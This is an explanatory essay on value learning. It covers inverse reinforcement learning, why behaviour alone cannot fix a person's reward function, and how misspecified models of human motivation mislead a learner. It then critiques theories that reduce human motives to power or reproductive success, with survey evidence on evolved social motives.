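# Which theory of human motivation should an AI that learns human values assume?

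## Why an AI that learns values from behaviour must assume a theory of motivation

Value learning means building AI systems that work out what people value from evidence, instead of pursuing a goal that a programmer fixed in advance. The evidence can be speech or ratings, but much of the research starts from what people do when they have a choice. This approach is appealing because most of what people want from a machine is hard to write down. Nobody has a formula for a clean table or a scrambled egg, two examples that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) takes from earlier work on robots. A machine might still learn what counts as one by watching people who know.

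The same behaviour can have different motives. Someone who works late every night may want the money, fear the boss, love the work or dread going home. An observer can only choose among these explanations by assuming something about what motivates people. Psychologists and biologists have proposed many theories, ranging from a single drive behind everything to survey-based lists of a dozen or more values. An AI that assumes the wrong theory can observe a person for years and still misread their motives.

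### Learning a reward function from choices

The main technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores each situation or action by how much the agent wants it, and the machine searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine instead observes an agent's behaviour and infers the reward function that the agent seems to be pursuing.

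Take Anna, who finishes work at five on a Friday. Her colleagues are going for a drink, and she can join them or go home. Suppose that three things might matter to her: company, her standing with the manager (who usually comes along) and rest. The standard way to write her reward is as a weighted sum:

R = w1·f1 + w2·f2 + ... + wn·fn

Each feature f measures how much of one thing an option provides, and each w is the weight Anna puts on it. Drinks provide company and standing, and home provides rest. If each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent, R(drinks) = w1 + w2 and R(home) = w3.

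Anna will not do the same thing every Friday, so the learner also needs a rule that links reward to the probability of an action. The usual one is the Boltzmann rule, which economists know as the logit model:

P(drinks) = exp(β·R(drinks)) / [exp(β·R(drinks)) + exp(β·R(home))]

The temperature parameter β sets how consistent Anna's choices are. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always takes the better option. If going for drinks gives her one more unit of reward than not going, she goes 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. (When a choice has later consequences, the sum of present reward and discounted expected future reward replaces R in the formula.) The learner applies the rule backwards. If Anna goes on 73 Fridays out of 100 and the learner assumes β = 1, it concludes that w1 + w2 − w3 is about 1.

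This works well in some settings. In what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application, a team used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. But people disagree far more about what matters in a life than about what matters on a drive, and an AI that learns values has to start from someone's account of what matters.

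### The list, the prior and the planner

A theory of motivation enters the calculation in three places, starting with the list of features. Suppose Anna goes for drinks just as often on Fridays when the manager is away. A learner with company on its list would infer that standing has a weight near zero. But suppose the learner's designer thought that people seek only standing and comfort. Drinks without the manager then offer nothing on the list, so the only weights that fit Anna's behaviour are zero for standing and −1 for rest. The learner concludes that she dislikes resting, and seeing more of these Fridays makes it more certain. An assistant acting on this result would fill her free evenings so that she didn't have to rest.

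That is misspecification, which means that the learner's assumptions about people are false in a way that more data does not correct. Anna's actual reward function lay outside the learner's hypothesis space, the set of reward functions it can consider. The widely used maximum-entropy version of the method adjusts the weights until a simulated person would collect each listed feature as often as the real person does. If a feature is missing from the list, the learner can only attribute its effect on behaviour to the features that are listed.

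The prior is how likely the learner thinks each hypothesis is before it sees any behaviour. It matters most when features occur together. If the manager comes every Friday, Anna always gets company and standing together, so any split of the weight between them fits her behaviour equally well. If a designer convinced that people live for status builds that belief into the prior, the learner will conclude that Anna values status. A method with no explicit prior can still favour some hypotheses. Ng and Russell's original method had none, but Rawat and Rust recount a later proof that it corresponds to a Bayesian method whose prior favours sparse rewards, which give most features zero weight.

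The learner must also assume a planner, which is the process, including errors and biases, that turns what a person wants into what the person does. The Boltzmann rule is one such planner. It assumes that people make random mistakes, and fewer of them when more is at stake, but real mistakes have patterns. Perhaps Anna cannot turn down an invitation face to face and later regrets accepting. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann rule will wrongly conclude from her regular attendance that she strongly likes going.

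A learner that treats such lapses as odd tastes can still predict behaviour poorly. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated driver who tends to overlook ice on the road. The researchers gave standard inverse reinforcement learning the driver's true reward function and let it add a bonus for driving on ice and estimate the driver's randomness and discounting of the future. The fit was still poor. The original driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, while the fitted one largely avoided the second and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The researchers chose this one scenario to show that the failure can happen, so it does not show how often it does.

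The same team also ran the inference in the other direction. Given the drivers' true rewards, the method recovered most of their attentional biases from their behaviour. According to Rawat and Rust, economists have similarly used professional tennis players' choices to infer what they believe about their serves, since servers plainly want to win the game. An observer who knows either what people want or what errors they make can infer the other from their behaviour, but a value learner starts out knowing neither.

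### Three readings of one behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone does not determine a person's reward function. Suppose a person has a reward function R and a planner p that turns it into a policy π, so p(R) = π. The policy is what the person does in every possible situation. The learner sees only π and has to infer both p and R. But for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and always output π.

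Suppose, to keep things simple, that Anna goes for drinks every single Friday. Three of the ways to split this behaviour are:

| Reading | Reward for drinks | Reward for home | Planner | What a helpful assistant would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward | Reserve a table |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Goes for drinks whatever the rewards are | Nothing |
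| Perverse | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward | Get her out of it |

All three readings predict drinks next Friday and every Friday after that. Watching longer cannot help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows the whole policy. This makes the problem worse than the confusion between company and standing, which a few Fridays without the manager would resolve. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the learner does on the person's behalf, it cannot rule out a reward function under which its conduct is at least half as bad as the worst conceivable mistake.

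A learner that prefers the simplest explanation still cannot rule out the perverse Anna, absurd as she may seem. Giving simpler hypotheses a higher prior overcomes most "no free lunch" results of this kind, but not this one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this by measuring simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Given any planner and reward that fit the behaviour, a program can generate π by running the planner on the reward, so the shortest description of π is at most slightly longer than that of the simplest pair that fits. Getting from π to any of the three pairs in the table takes only another line or two of code. All three are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

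The account that a sensible observer would give of a human being is probably much longer, because it has to include the size of every bias in every situation. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what people will pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full description of the human planner would have to include countless details like this. Even if a learner found the sensible account, reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner would describe a person who wants the exact opposite but behaves identically, and that description would be only two minus signs longer.

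The claim that a realistic account of people is more complex than the degenerate ones is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence from psychology. The results about the table's three pairs and the flipped account are proofs, but they hold only for programming languages in which those constructions are short, and one could rig a language so that they aren't. The argument from the flipped account is the strongest because it doesn't depend on any claim about how complicated people are.

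Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. These normative assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann call them, are beliefs about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Examples would be "People do not systematically pursue the opposite of what they want" and "Regret is a sign of a mistake". Asking Anna what she wants does not remove the need for such assumptions, because her answer is also behaviour, and the learner has to assume something about how answers relate to wants.

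A theory of motivation can supply such assumptions. Accurate prediction cannot be the only test of such a theory, because two theories may predict every action equally well and still imply completely different things about what the person would be grateful for.

### How much a slightly wrong model costs

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters greatly whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Theorists have reached conclusions on this question that seem contradictory.

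*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) makes the pessimistic case. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all possible policies in the same order, to 1, where the orders are opposite. At 0.5 the two are roughly unrelated. The paper proves that if the learner is wrong by any amount about how steeply a person discounts the future, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible. The same holds if the learner's model of how actions lead to outcomes differs from the one behind the person's behaviour.

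A version of their example shows why. We can turn any reward function for Anna into a second one by adding 95 points for drinks tonight and subtracting 100 for the tired morning that follows. If she values tomorrow's reward at 0.95 of today's, the two changes cancel (95 − 0.95 × 100 = 0) and she behaves the same under both functions. If she values it at 0.90, the second function favours drinks by 5 points more than the first, which may be enough to reverse her choice. Multiplying both changes by a thousand widens that gap to 5,000 points. However small the error about discounting, some pair of reward functions is equivalent under one discount rate and sharply different under the other.

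If a learner assumes the wrong temperature for Anna, the error is harmless because it scales all her weights by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) begins with a similarly negative theorem. When actions are continuous, for any data and any model of the person, there could be a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. The proof uses an unusual person, who deviates from the model at exactly the actions the learner recorded. The paper then gives a condition that rules such people out. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never push them towards vanilla. Under the formal version of this condition (strong log-concavity), the expected squared error in the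 reward is at most a constant times the average error in the model of behaviour, so a better model of people guarantees a tighter limit on the error in the reward.

Their experiments fit the hopeful result. In small grid worlds, they simulated people who discount the future too steeply or overrate their control over events. They also had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the learner's model of the player from a near-perfect pilot towards one trained on the real flights, the error in the inferred reward fell without any sharp jumps.

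In these tests, the learner had to infer only a single number, which was the value of the goal in the grid worlds and the position of the pad in Lunar Lander. It knew from the outset what sort of thing the person was after. The experiments are decent evidence that a learner with the right list can tolerate a mildly wrong planner, but they don't test a case like Anna's, where the list has no entry for company. Skalse and Abate also object that the proof assumes only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that nobody knows how often the log-concavity condition holds for real people.

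*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an encouraging bound for demonstrators who are slightly mistaken about their task: the learned reward carries over to new settings about as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour would. But the bound assumes that some reward function close to the true one explains what the demonstrator does, and whether this holds for people is in doubt. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) addresses a different weakness. Earlier methods that allow for human error mostly treat a person's way of acting as fixed, whereas people learn as they go.

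The most worrying new result concerns attention. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) studies the comparisons that companies use to train chatbots, in which a person sees two answers and picks the better one. Under the standard model, which is the Boltzmann rule with two options, a vote near 50–50 means the answers are about equally good. Xing points out that it can also mean one answer is much better in a way that is hard to notice. Inattention would act like a wrong temperature and do no harm if it were the same in every comparison, but when it varies between comparisons it can reverse the inferred ranking of the answers.

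In Xing's example, A is better than B and B is better than C, and the majority votes correctly on every pair. But people attend ten times as closely when comparing B with C as when comparing A with C. B therefore beats C by a wide margin while A beats C only narrowly, so the best-fitting scores put B above A. Something similar seems to happen in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The margins there don't add up, and the discrepancies are larger than chance would explain, so no single score per chatbot can reproduce them. To an AI that learns values from choices, a goal whose benefits are hard to see at the moment of choice will therefore look like one that people barely have.

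Skalse and Abate suggest one way to reduce the failures their theorems describe. These failures depend on extreme reward functions, like the one that gives Anna thousands of points tonight and takes them back in the morning. Restricting the hypothesis space to rewards that people might plausibly have could remove the dangerous pairs, provided that the true reward stays in the space. A good theory of motivation would provide such a restriction, but one that is too narrow would also exclude the true reward.

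### What the learner is trying to find

People use "value", "motive", "need" and "preference" loosely, but different theories of motivation often describe different ones. A preference is a ranking of options: Anna prefers drinks to going home. Her revealed preference is what her choices imply she wants, as opposed to what she says she wants. A motive is a psychological state that pushes behaviour towards one kind of goal, whether or not the person endorses it. Anna's motive might be fear of her manager's disapproval, which she would be embarrassed to admit. A value is a goal or standard that she endorses and uses to judge her own conduct, such as being there for her family. A need is a condition that must be met for her to do well, whether or not she wants it, and on this Friday it may be sleep.

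All four can conflict on the same evening. Inverse reinforcement learning infers whatever best explains behaviour, which will tend to be closer to Anna's motives than to her values or needs. An assistant that faithfully followed the result might help her act on her fear of the manager. So a theory that predicts behaviour well can still be a poor guide to helping people.

Evolutionary theories must also distinguish ultimate from proximate explanations. An ultimate explanation gives the reason selection favoured a trait, while a proximate explanation describes what the creature feels, wants and responds to. The ultimate explanation of parental love is that ancestors who cared for their young left more surviving descendants. The proximate explanation is that parents respond to their child's crying and want that child to be safe and happy. Adoptive parents love a child to whom they passed on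 no genes. A learner that assumed the human reward function was reproductive success would expect them to be indifferent, and would have to treat their devotion as a malfunction of the planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann reach the same point from the technical side. Some researchers hope to explain human biases as good solutions to problems our ancestors faced, which would give value learners a principled model of the planner. That would require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which they write "is certainly not the case". Evolutionary history can still inform the prior, because it affects which motives people are likely to have.

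To compare theories of motivation for this purpose, we need to identify what moves people according to each theory, and whether the theory is about motives, values or needs. We then need to check it against surveys and observed behaviour, including evidence from outside the countries where most psychologists work. We also need to work out what a learner would infer if it assumed the theory: which features it would lack, which features it would expect to have large weights, and which of a person's actions it would treat as mistakes.

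## One drive behind every goal: power and reproductive success

A designer could have an AI assume that people have only one basic motive. Paul J. Watson, a biologist who studies the evolution of social and sexual behaviour, argued for this view in *The fundamental human value is power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum dated 30 March 2023. Readers voted the post down to a score of −1, and few researchers would go as far as Watson. But weaker forms of the view are common, and Watson sets out the reasoning unusually openly.

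Watson defines power as access to resources and security, and argues that natural selection should have given every species, including ours, a drive to get and keep it. Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants than the competition, and resources and security help an animal survive, find mates and raise young in almost any environment. Since only relative success counts, no amount of power is ever enough. People also care about honesty, God, learning and their friends, but Watson treats these as secondary values, each a way of gaining power that suits a particular person in a particular culture.

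Many people admire competence and kindness and dislike those who grab power, which seems to count against the theory. A commenter on YouTube similarly complained that Watson was confusing power with competence. Watson replied that competence and prestige are routes to power, because less competent people get less access to resources and security. Cooperation is another route, since people who work together often compete better against everyone else. This reply makes the theory far more plausible than the claim that everyone is a bully. The theory is compatible with devoted nurses and generous neighbours, as long as devotion and generosity tended to benefit our ancestors.

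If Watson were right, value learning would be much easier. The learner would need only one feature, the same in every country, and could ignore people's own accounts of why they act.

### Motives that people hide from themselves

Most people would deny that they live for power, and in surveys they rank it near the bottom of their values. They could be sincere and still be wrong. In the 1970s, the biologist Robert Trivers suggested that natural selection could favour minds that hide some of their motives from themselves, because this makes those motives easier to hide from others. People who believe their own false story do not show the nerves and inconsistencies that give liars away.

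Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson based a book on this idea, *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018). They argue that selfish motives explain much more of people's behavior than people admit. In their view, people give to charity partly to look generous, buy medical care for relatives partly to show that they care, and go to university partly to impress employers. They do not reduce everything to one drive, and they accept that nobler motives exist too.

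If people give to charity in order to look generous, they should give more when someone is watching. A well-known 2006 study suggested that even a picture of eyes can have this effect. In a university coffee room where people paid for their drinks through an honesty box, they paid nearly three times as much in weeks when a poster showed a pair of eyes as in weeks when it showed flowers.

Rotella, Sparks and colleagues (2021), in *No effect of 'watching eyes'*, tested whether a picture of eyes or real observation makes people more generous. They asked about 350 students at two Canadian universities to divide 10 dollars between themselves and another participant. Some students decided in private. Others first saw stylised eyes on the computer screen. A third group knew their decision would go up on a board beside the number they wore on a lanyard. The third group felt more observed, but neither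 they nor the group that saw the eyes gave more than the students who decided in private.

Other experiments with pictures have mostly been disappointing too. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, Stefanie Northover and colleagues combined 26 experiments on how much people gave and 27 on whether they gave anything, and found no effect of eyes and similar cues on either. In *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, Nettle (2022) defends the coffee-room study, which he helped run. He suggests that the effect may be real in some everyday settings even if it is fragile in laboratory games, in which case more laboratory games will not settle the matter.

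The evidence is better for real observers. Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018), in *Does observability affect prosociality?*, pooled 134 effects from 117 papers and found that people were slightly more generous and helpful when others could see what they did. The correlation was 0.14, so being observed accounted for about 2% of the variation. The effect was larger when people expected their choice to change how others in the experiment would treat them, and when they played repeatedly. Both results make sense if people are protecting their reputations.

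Reputation is therefore one reason why people give, but these experiments fall far short of showing that it is the main one. A defender of hidden motives could reply that people who give in secret are following habits that evolved in small groups, where few acts stayed secret for long. That may be true, but what matters to a value learner is the motive itself, and someone who gives without any thought of being seen has generosity as a motive, whatever the reason selection favoured it.

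A learner that assumed hidden motives would also have to decide what to do about them. Suppose Anna donates to a malaria charity mostly because her friends do, but sincerely endorses the aim of saving lives. An assistant that served her motive would make sure her friends heard about the donation, while one that served her value would check whether the charity was effective. Even conclusive proof that she gave for show would not settle which kind of help she would appreciate.

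### From what selection rewards to what people want

Watson's argument has a similar gap. Selection for power is an ultimate explanation, but a learner needs a proximate one. Watson writes that people may "consciously and sincerely" strive for competence, prestige and other good qualities, and that our minds evolved to do so because these lead to power. On that account, power explains why the striving evolved, but people want these qualities themselves. Watson also makes a bolder claim about the mind, that people are always scanning for chances to gain power, often without knowing it. This might be true, but it doesn't follow from natural selection.

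Tooby and Cosmides (2015), in *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology*, describe a closely related mistake they call fitness teleology, which is explaining what people do by its contribution to reproduction, as though reproduction were their goal. Tooby and Cosmides, who helped found evolutionary psychology, object to this kind of evolutionary explanation because it leaves out the mind.

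They point out that selection cannot act on behaviour directly. Running helps an animal survive if it runs away from a lion but not if it runs towards one, so what matters is the link between information and action. Neural circuits produce that link. Mutations alter the circuits, and the versions that spread are those that led to more descendants in past environments. An animal alive today inherits these circuits and acts on them whether or not they still help it to reproduce, which is why they describe organisms as "adaptation executers, not fitness pursuers."

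Tooby and Cosmides also doubt that evolution could have built a creature that pursues fitness as a goal. Such a creature would have to work out which action in any situation would leave the most descendants over the long run, and no brain or computer can do that. Selection can much more easily build a taste for sugar or a fear of heights. They conclude that the brain contains many specialised programs, because a program that is good at choosing food would be bad at choosing a mate or spotting a cheat. Psychologists disagree about how specialised these programs are. The case against fitness as a goal doesn't depend on the answer, because a general-purpose learner that found food, warmth and company rewarding would not be pursuing fitness either.

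The same reasoning explains how selection that looks selfish can produce unselfish people. Economists long puzzled over why people cooperate with strangers they will never meet again. Tooby and Cosmides describe simulations in which agents cannot be sure whether an encounter is a one-off or the start of a long relationship. An agent that mistakes a future partner for a stranger loses the benefits of repeated cooperation, and the simulated agents evolved to be generous even in encounters that turned out to be one-offs. Those benefits explain why generosity evolved, but the agents do not need to expect a benefit each time they are generous.

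Selection could still have built a drive for power as a rough stand-in for fitness, just as it built hunger. But we would need behavioural evidence for it, and it's hard to think of any behaviour that Watson would accept as counting against it. If people give their money away, they gain prestige, and if they obey, they gain protection. Watson writes of any other values one might name, "Without fail they all translate into the pursuit of power." When a forum reader suggested that power itself comes from having choices, Watson largely agreed and described a feedback loop in which power brings more choices and choices bring more power.

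Other goals can also explain the pursuit of power. Money and safety are useful for nearly every goal, so a person who wants to paint, raise children or win religious converts will seek both. If power is a common means to many different ends, we should expect to see people pursue it everywhere. To tell the two explanations apart, we have to look at what people do when power conflicts with their other goals.

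### Why rich people do not have ten children

Having children is such a case, and it also tests the idea that people seek reproductive success itself. If people did, those with the most resources should raise as many children as they could support. But birth rates fell as countries grew richer. The United Nations put the world average at 2.3 births per woman in 2024, down from 3.3 in 1990, and more than half of all countries are below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population stable. South Korea's rate in 2024 was 0.75. Tooby and Cosmides also point out that many men pay prostitutes for sex that they hope will not lead to a child, yet sperm banks have to pay men to donate.

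The relationship within a country can be different. Among Swedish men born between 1940 and 1970, those who earned more over their lives had more children, and for women the link changed from negative to positive across those birth years. Much of this comes from childlessness among people with low incomes, though, and rich Swedes do not have very large families.

Defenders of fitness-seeking reply that small families may be a long-term investment. Parents with only two children can give each a better education and a larger inheritance, which might leave the family with more descendants a few generations later. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested this with records of about 14,000 people born at a hospital in Uppsala between 1915 and 1929. They traced these people's parents and all their registered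 descendants up to 2009.

Small families did bring worldly success. People from families with one or two children got school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than people from families with seven or more. They were also more likely to go to university and had higher incomes. Their children and grandchildren had the same advantages to a lesser degree, and the advantages were greatest in families that were already well off.

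People who had more children also scored higher on a measure of long-run reproduction, across the whole range of family sizes and with no sign of levelling off among the largest. To calculate the score, the researchers estimated how many more children each living descendant would have and weighted descendants by genetic closeness, so that a child counted for a half, a grandchild for a quarter, and so on. Members of the cohort had 1.7 children on average, far below the number that would have maximised their descendants.

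The study covered one region of one country with a generous welfare state, and the researchers had no genetic data. Still, it followed a large, representative group for much longer than earlier work had, and its results count strongly against the investment theory. Goodman and colleagues think the results fit a suggestion by the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan. Wealth and status used to be good predictors of how many surviving children a person had, so selection gave people a drive to seek them and to limit their families accordingly. In a modern economy, seeking wealth and status can absorb almost unlimited effort, and people keep doing it at the expense of having descendants.

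Kaplan's suggestion saves part of Watson's theory, because people could want power even when pursuing it leaves them with fewer descendants. But a desire for power alone would predict too few children, just as a desire for reproductive success would predict too many. Children take money and sleep, as well as time from a career, and a Swede with a public pension does not need them for security in old age. Yet the averages in the Uppsala study imply that about three-quarters of the cohort had at least one child. Explaining this by saying that parents gain status, or some subtler kind of security, from having children would stretch "power" to include anything for which people will give up money and sleep.

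### Status as one motive among several

The narrower claim that people have a fundamental desire for status has much better support. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, reviewed research from psychology, economics, public health and other fields. They define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that other people give someone, and power as influence through control of resources or the capacity to punish. For example, employees may defer to a boss who got the job through an uncle only because they have to, in which case the boss has power but no status.

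To count as fundamental in the review, a motive must affect long-term well-being or health and drive many kinds of behaviour. It must also be an end in itself rather than a by-product of another motive, and appear across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities.

Some of the evidence is impressive. In one set of studies, people with higher status among their friends, colleagues or neighbours were happier, with an average standardised coefficient of 0.45. Business students' happiness rose or fell with their status when they left university for work. A meta-analysis of 208 studies found that stress hormones rose over three times as much when other people might judge a performance badly as when no one was judging. In a survey of 1,500 office workers, seven in ten said they would give up a pay rise for a grander job title, such as "data storage specialist" instead of "filing clerk".

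The main rival explanation is that people want status in order to be liked and accepted. Anderson and colleagues looked for studies that measured both status and acceptance, and in each one status still predicted well-being after controlling for acceptance. People also seek status in ways that make them less likeable, such as boasting or refusing to ask for help.

The review offers weaker evidence that the motive is universal, and it describes the cross-cultural research as scant. The largest study it cites covered over 60,000 people in 123 countries and found that feeling respected predicted happiness everywhere. But the study asked people whether others treated them with respect and whether they felt proud of something, and a person can want decent treatment without wanting to rank above anyone. In another study, only 55% of participants wanted to be at or near the top of their groups.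 The review suggests that the rest thought their groups expected them to accept a lower place. That may be right, but a critic could reasonably conclude that they didn't want high rank.

Even a reader convinced by this review would have to reject the theory that power is behind every goal. A motive counts as an end in itself only if it is independent of other motives, so there must be other motives, and Anderson and colleagues treat the need to belong as one of them. The office workers who preferred a title to a rise were choosing status over resources, and Watson's definition of power would have trouble separating the two. People also care about rank more for some goods than for others. They often prefer earning more than their neighbours to earning more in absolute terms, but they care much less about having longer holidays or better health than other people.

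A learner should therefore include status among its features. It would still have to find out how a given person pursues status, because theorists disagree about what earns it. *Psychological foundations of human status allocation* (Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss, 2020) distinguishes theories based on competence, theories based on conflict, and theories that allow for both. A learner that expects people to win status by being useful will interpret a workplace argument differently from one that expects them to win it by intimidation.

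### What a learner with one feature would conclude

Suppose Anna can spend each Sunday either working overtime or visiting a seriously ill friend. She visits on 73 Sundays out of 100. A learner whose only feature is power counts the overtime as worth 2 units to her and the visit as apparently worth nothing. The learner has also observed her working hard for pay all week, so it cannot conclude that she dislikes power.

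The natural fix is to count future power as well. At β = 1, the Boltzmann rule implies that the visit is worth 1 unit more to Anna than the overtime, so the learner treats her kindness as an investment and concludes that she expects her friend to give her about 3 units of power later. If she visited on 95 Sundays instead, the learner would conclude that she expects about 5 units. For any frequency between never and always, some amount of expected future power would fit.

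This learner cannot discover that it is wrong. It can say that Anna's investment paid off if her friend recovers and finds her a better job, and that she hoped to impress the family or misjudged the odds if the friend dies. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any reward function can be made to fit any behaviour by pairing it with a suitable planner, and here the learner gets that fit by choosing what Anna believes about future payoffs. Poor predictions often reveal that a model is badly specified, as with the simulated driver on the icy road, but this learner can adjust the beliefs it attributes to Anna until its predictions are fine.

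A designer could prevent this by measuring the returns independently, for example by checking how much people gain from visiting dying friends. The theory would then be testable, and it would probably fail. Games that people play with strangers for money allow a similar check.

The assistant's help would go wrong even when its predictions were right. If Anna's visits were an investment, she would welcome an easier way to get the same benefit, so the assistant might send flowers in her name and sign her up for the overtime. If the friend were too ill to return the favor, it would suggest visiting someone healthier and better connected. Anna might well accept the extra money, because money is useful to her whatever she wants, and the assistant would count that as further evidence for its theory.

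Even if the theory were true and Anna's affection did disguise a search for power, it would not follow that an assistant should serve that search. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss arguments that natural selection shaped some of our values in ways that discredit them, and they contend that most approaches to aligning AI have to deal with such arguments. If Anna learned where her feelings came from, she might decide to distrust her desire for power rather than her affection, and keep visiting her friend.

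An AI can give a million people better health without making anyone else sicker, but insofar as people want rank, it can help one person only at another's expense. Watson also holds that no one ever has enough rank. If all assistants assumed this theory, they would set their users competing for the same positions, including users who had only wanted some free time.

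## A short list of evolved social motives

A designer who rejects the idea that people live for power can still draw the learner's list of features from evolution by including several motives instead of one. The psychologist Douglas Kenrick and his collaborators have spent many years working out which motives belong on such a list. They began with Abraham Maslow's 1943 pyramid of needs, which has hunger and other bodily needs at the bottom, followed by safety, affection, esteem and, at the top, self-actualization, which means fulfilling one's creative potential. In *Renovating the Pyramid of Needs* (2010), Kenrick, Griskevicius and colleagues kept the lower levels and replaced self-actualization with three goals: finding a mate, keeping a mate and raising children.

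### From recurring problems to separate motives

In Maslow's day, most psychologists assumed that people are born with a few drives, such as hunger and thirst, and learn their other desires by association. A child, for example, would come to want its mother's company because she feeds it. Maslow's graduate adviser, Harry Harlow, cast doubt on this view with rhesus monkeys raised in isolation. They preferred a soft dummy mother to a wire one even when all their food came from the wire one, so their desire for contact could not have come from hunger.

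Like Tooby and Cosmides, Kenrick and colleagues argue that different problems need different mental systems. After a new food makes them sick, rats learn to avoid its taste, while quail learn to avoid its appearance. This suits how they forage, since rats look for food in the dark and quail by day. If human motives are specialised in the same way, we can list the problems our ancestors faced in every generation and expect people to have a separate motive for each.

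People do not outgrow the earlier motives. A teenager who starts looking for a partner still wants friends, and even a successful artist thinks mainly about food when starving. Kenrick and colleagues therefore drew their pyramid with overlapping levels, and they expect current threats and opportunities to determine which motive is active.

Later versions of the list cover only social motives, so they leave out hunger and thirst. They add disease avoidance and widen parenting to care for all kin. The table shows the seven motives, with the reasons and some of the questionnaire statements from *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves* (Pick, Ko and colleagues, 2022).

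| Motive | Problem that ancestors faced | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Self-protection | Assault and murder were many times more common than today | "I think about how to protect myself from dangerous people" |
| Disease avoidance | Infections killed many infants and adults | "I avoid places and people that might carry diseases" |
| Affiliation | Families could not feed themselves without allies who shared food | "I would be extremely hurt if a friend excluded me" |
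| Status | Respected people had better access to resources and mates | "It's important to me that others respect my rank or position" |
| Mate seeking | Nobody has descendants without finding a mate | "I am interested in finding a new romantic/sexual partner" |
| Mate retention | Helpless infants did better with two parents | "It is important to me that my partner is sexually loyal to me" |
| Kin care | Relatives depended on each other for food and protection | "Caring for family members is important to me" |

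The statements come from the Fundamental Social Motives Inventory, a questionnaire that the psychologist Rebecca Neel and colleagues published in 2016. People rate its 66 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements form eleven scales, because three of the motives have more than one scale. Affiliation has separate scales for enjoying groups, wanting time alone and fearing exclusion. Mate retention has an extra scale for worry about a breakup, and kin care has one scale for family in general and another for the person's own children.

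### What people in 42 countries reported

*Family Matters* (Ko, Pick and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Kenrick's group, reported answers to the questionnaire from 7,296 people in 27 countries. In every country, people rated caring for family and keeping a partner above finding a new partner. This was a surprise because evolutionary psychologists, including Kenrick's group, have written far more about sexual attraction than about family life.

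Family care scored 1.62 standard deviations higher than mate seeking, which is a very large gap for psychology. Men scored higher than women on mate seeking, but only by 0.24 standard deviations. Even among single people, in a pool that also included American samples, family care scored about one standard deviation higher than mate seeking.

These figures include a correction. Ko, Pick and colleagues (2021), in *Corrigendum*, reported coding errors in the Spanish data on family care, mate retention and worry about breakups. Fixing the errors widened the gap between family care and mate seeking from 1.54 to 1.62 and reduced women's lead over men on mate retention from 0.31 to 0.23. The main conclusions stayed the same.

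Pick and colleagues' full dataset contains answers from 15,915 people in 42 countries, gathered in one wave from 2016 to 2019 and another between April and November 2020. In the first wave, mate retention averaged 5.69 out of 7, family care 5.66, status 4.60 and mate seeking 3.41. The gap between family care and mate seeking was smallest in Japan, where the averages were 5.34 and 4.18. Average concern with status ranged from 3.76 in Spain to 5.81 in Senegal, but family care scored higher than status in every country in both waves.

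The second wave fell in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, which made it a natural test of whether motives respond to threats. In *Family still matters*, Pick, Ko and colleagues (2022) compared the two waves in the 19 countries that had data from both. Disease avoidance rose by about half a standard deviation, from 4.04 to 4.70. Self-protection and concern for one's own children rose about half as much, while status and mate seeking fell slightly. Family care in general did not change significantly, and it remained higher than mate seeking in all 19 countries.

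The two waves surveyed different people, though, and the second group was about four years older on average. Some of the smaller changes might be due to this age difference, since mate seeking tends to fall and family care tends to rise as people get older.

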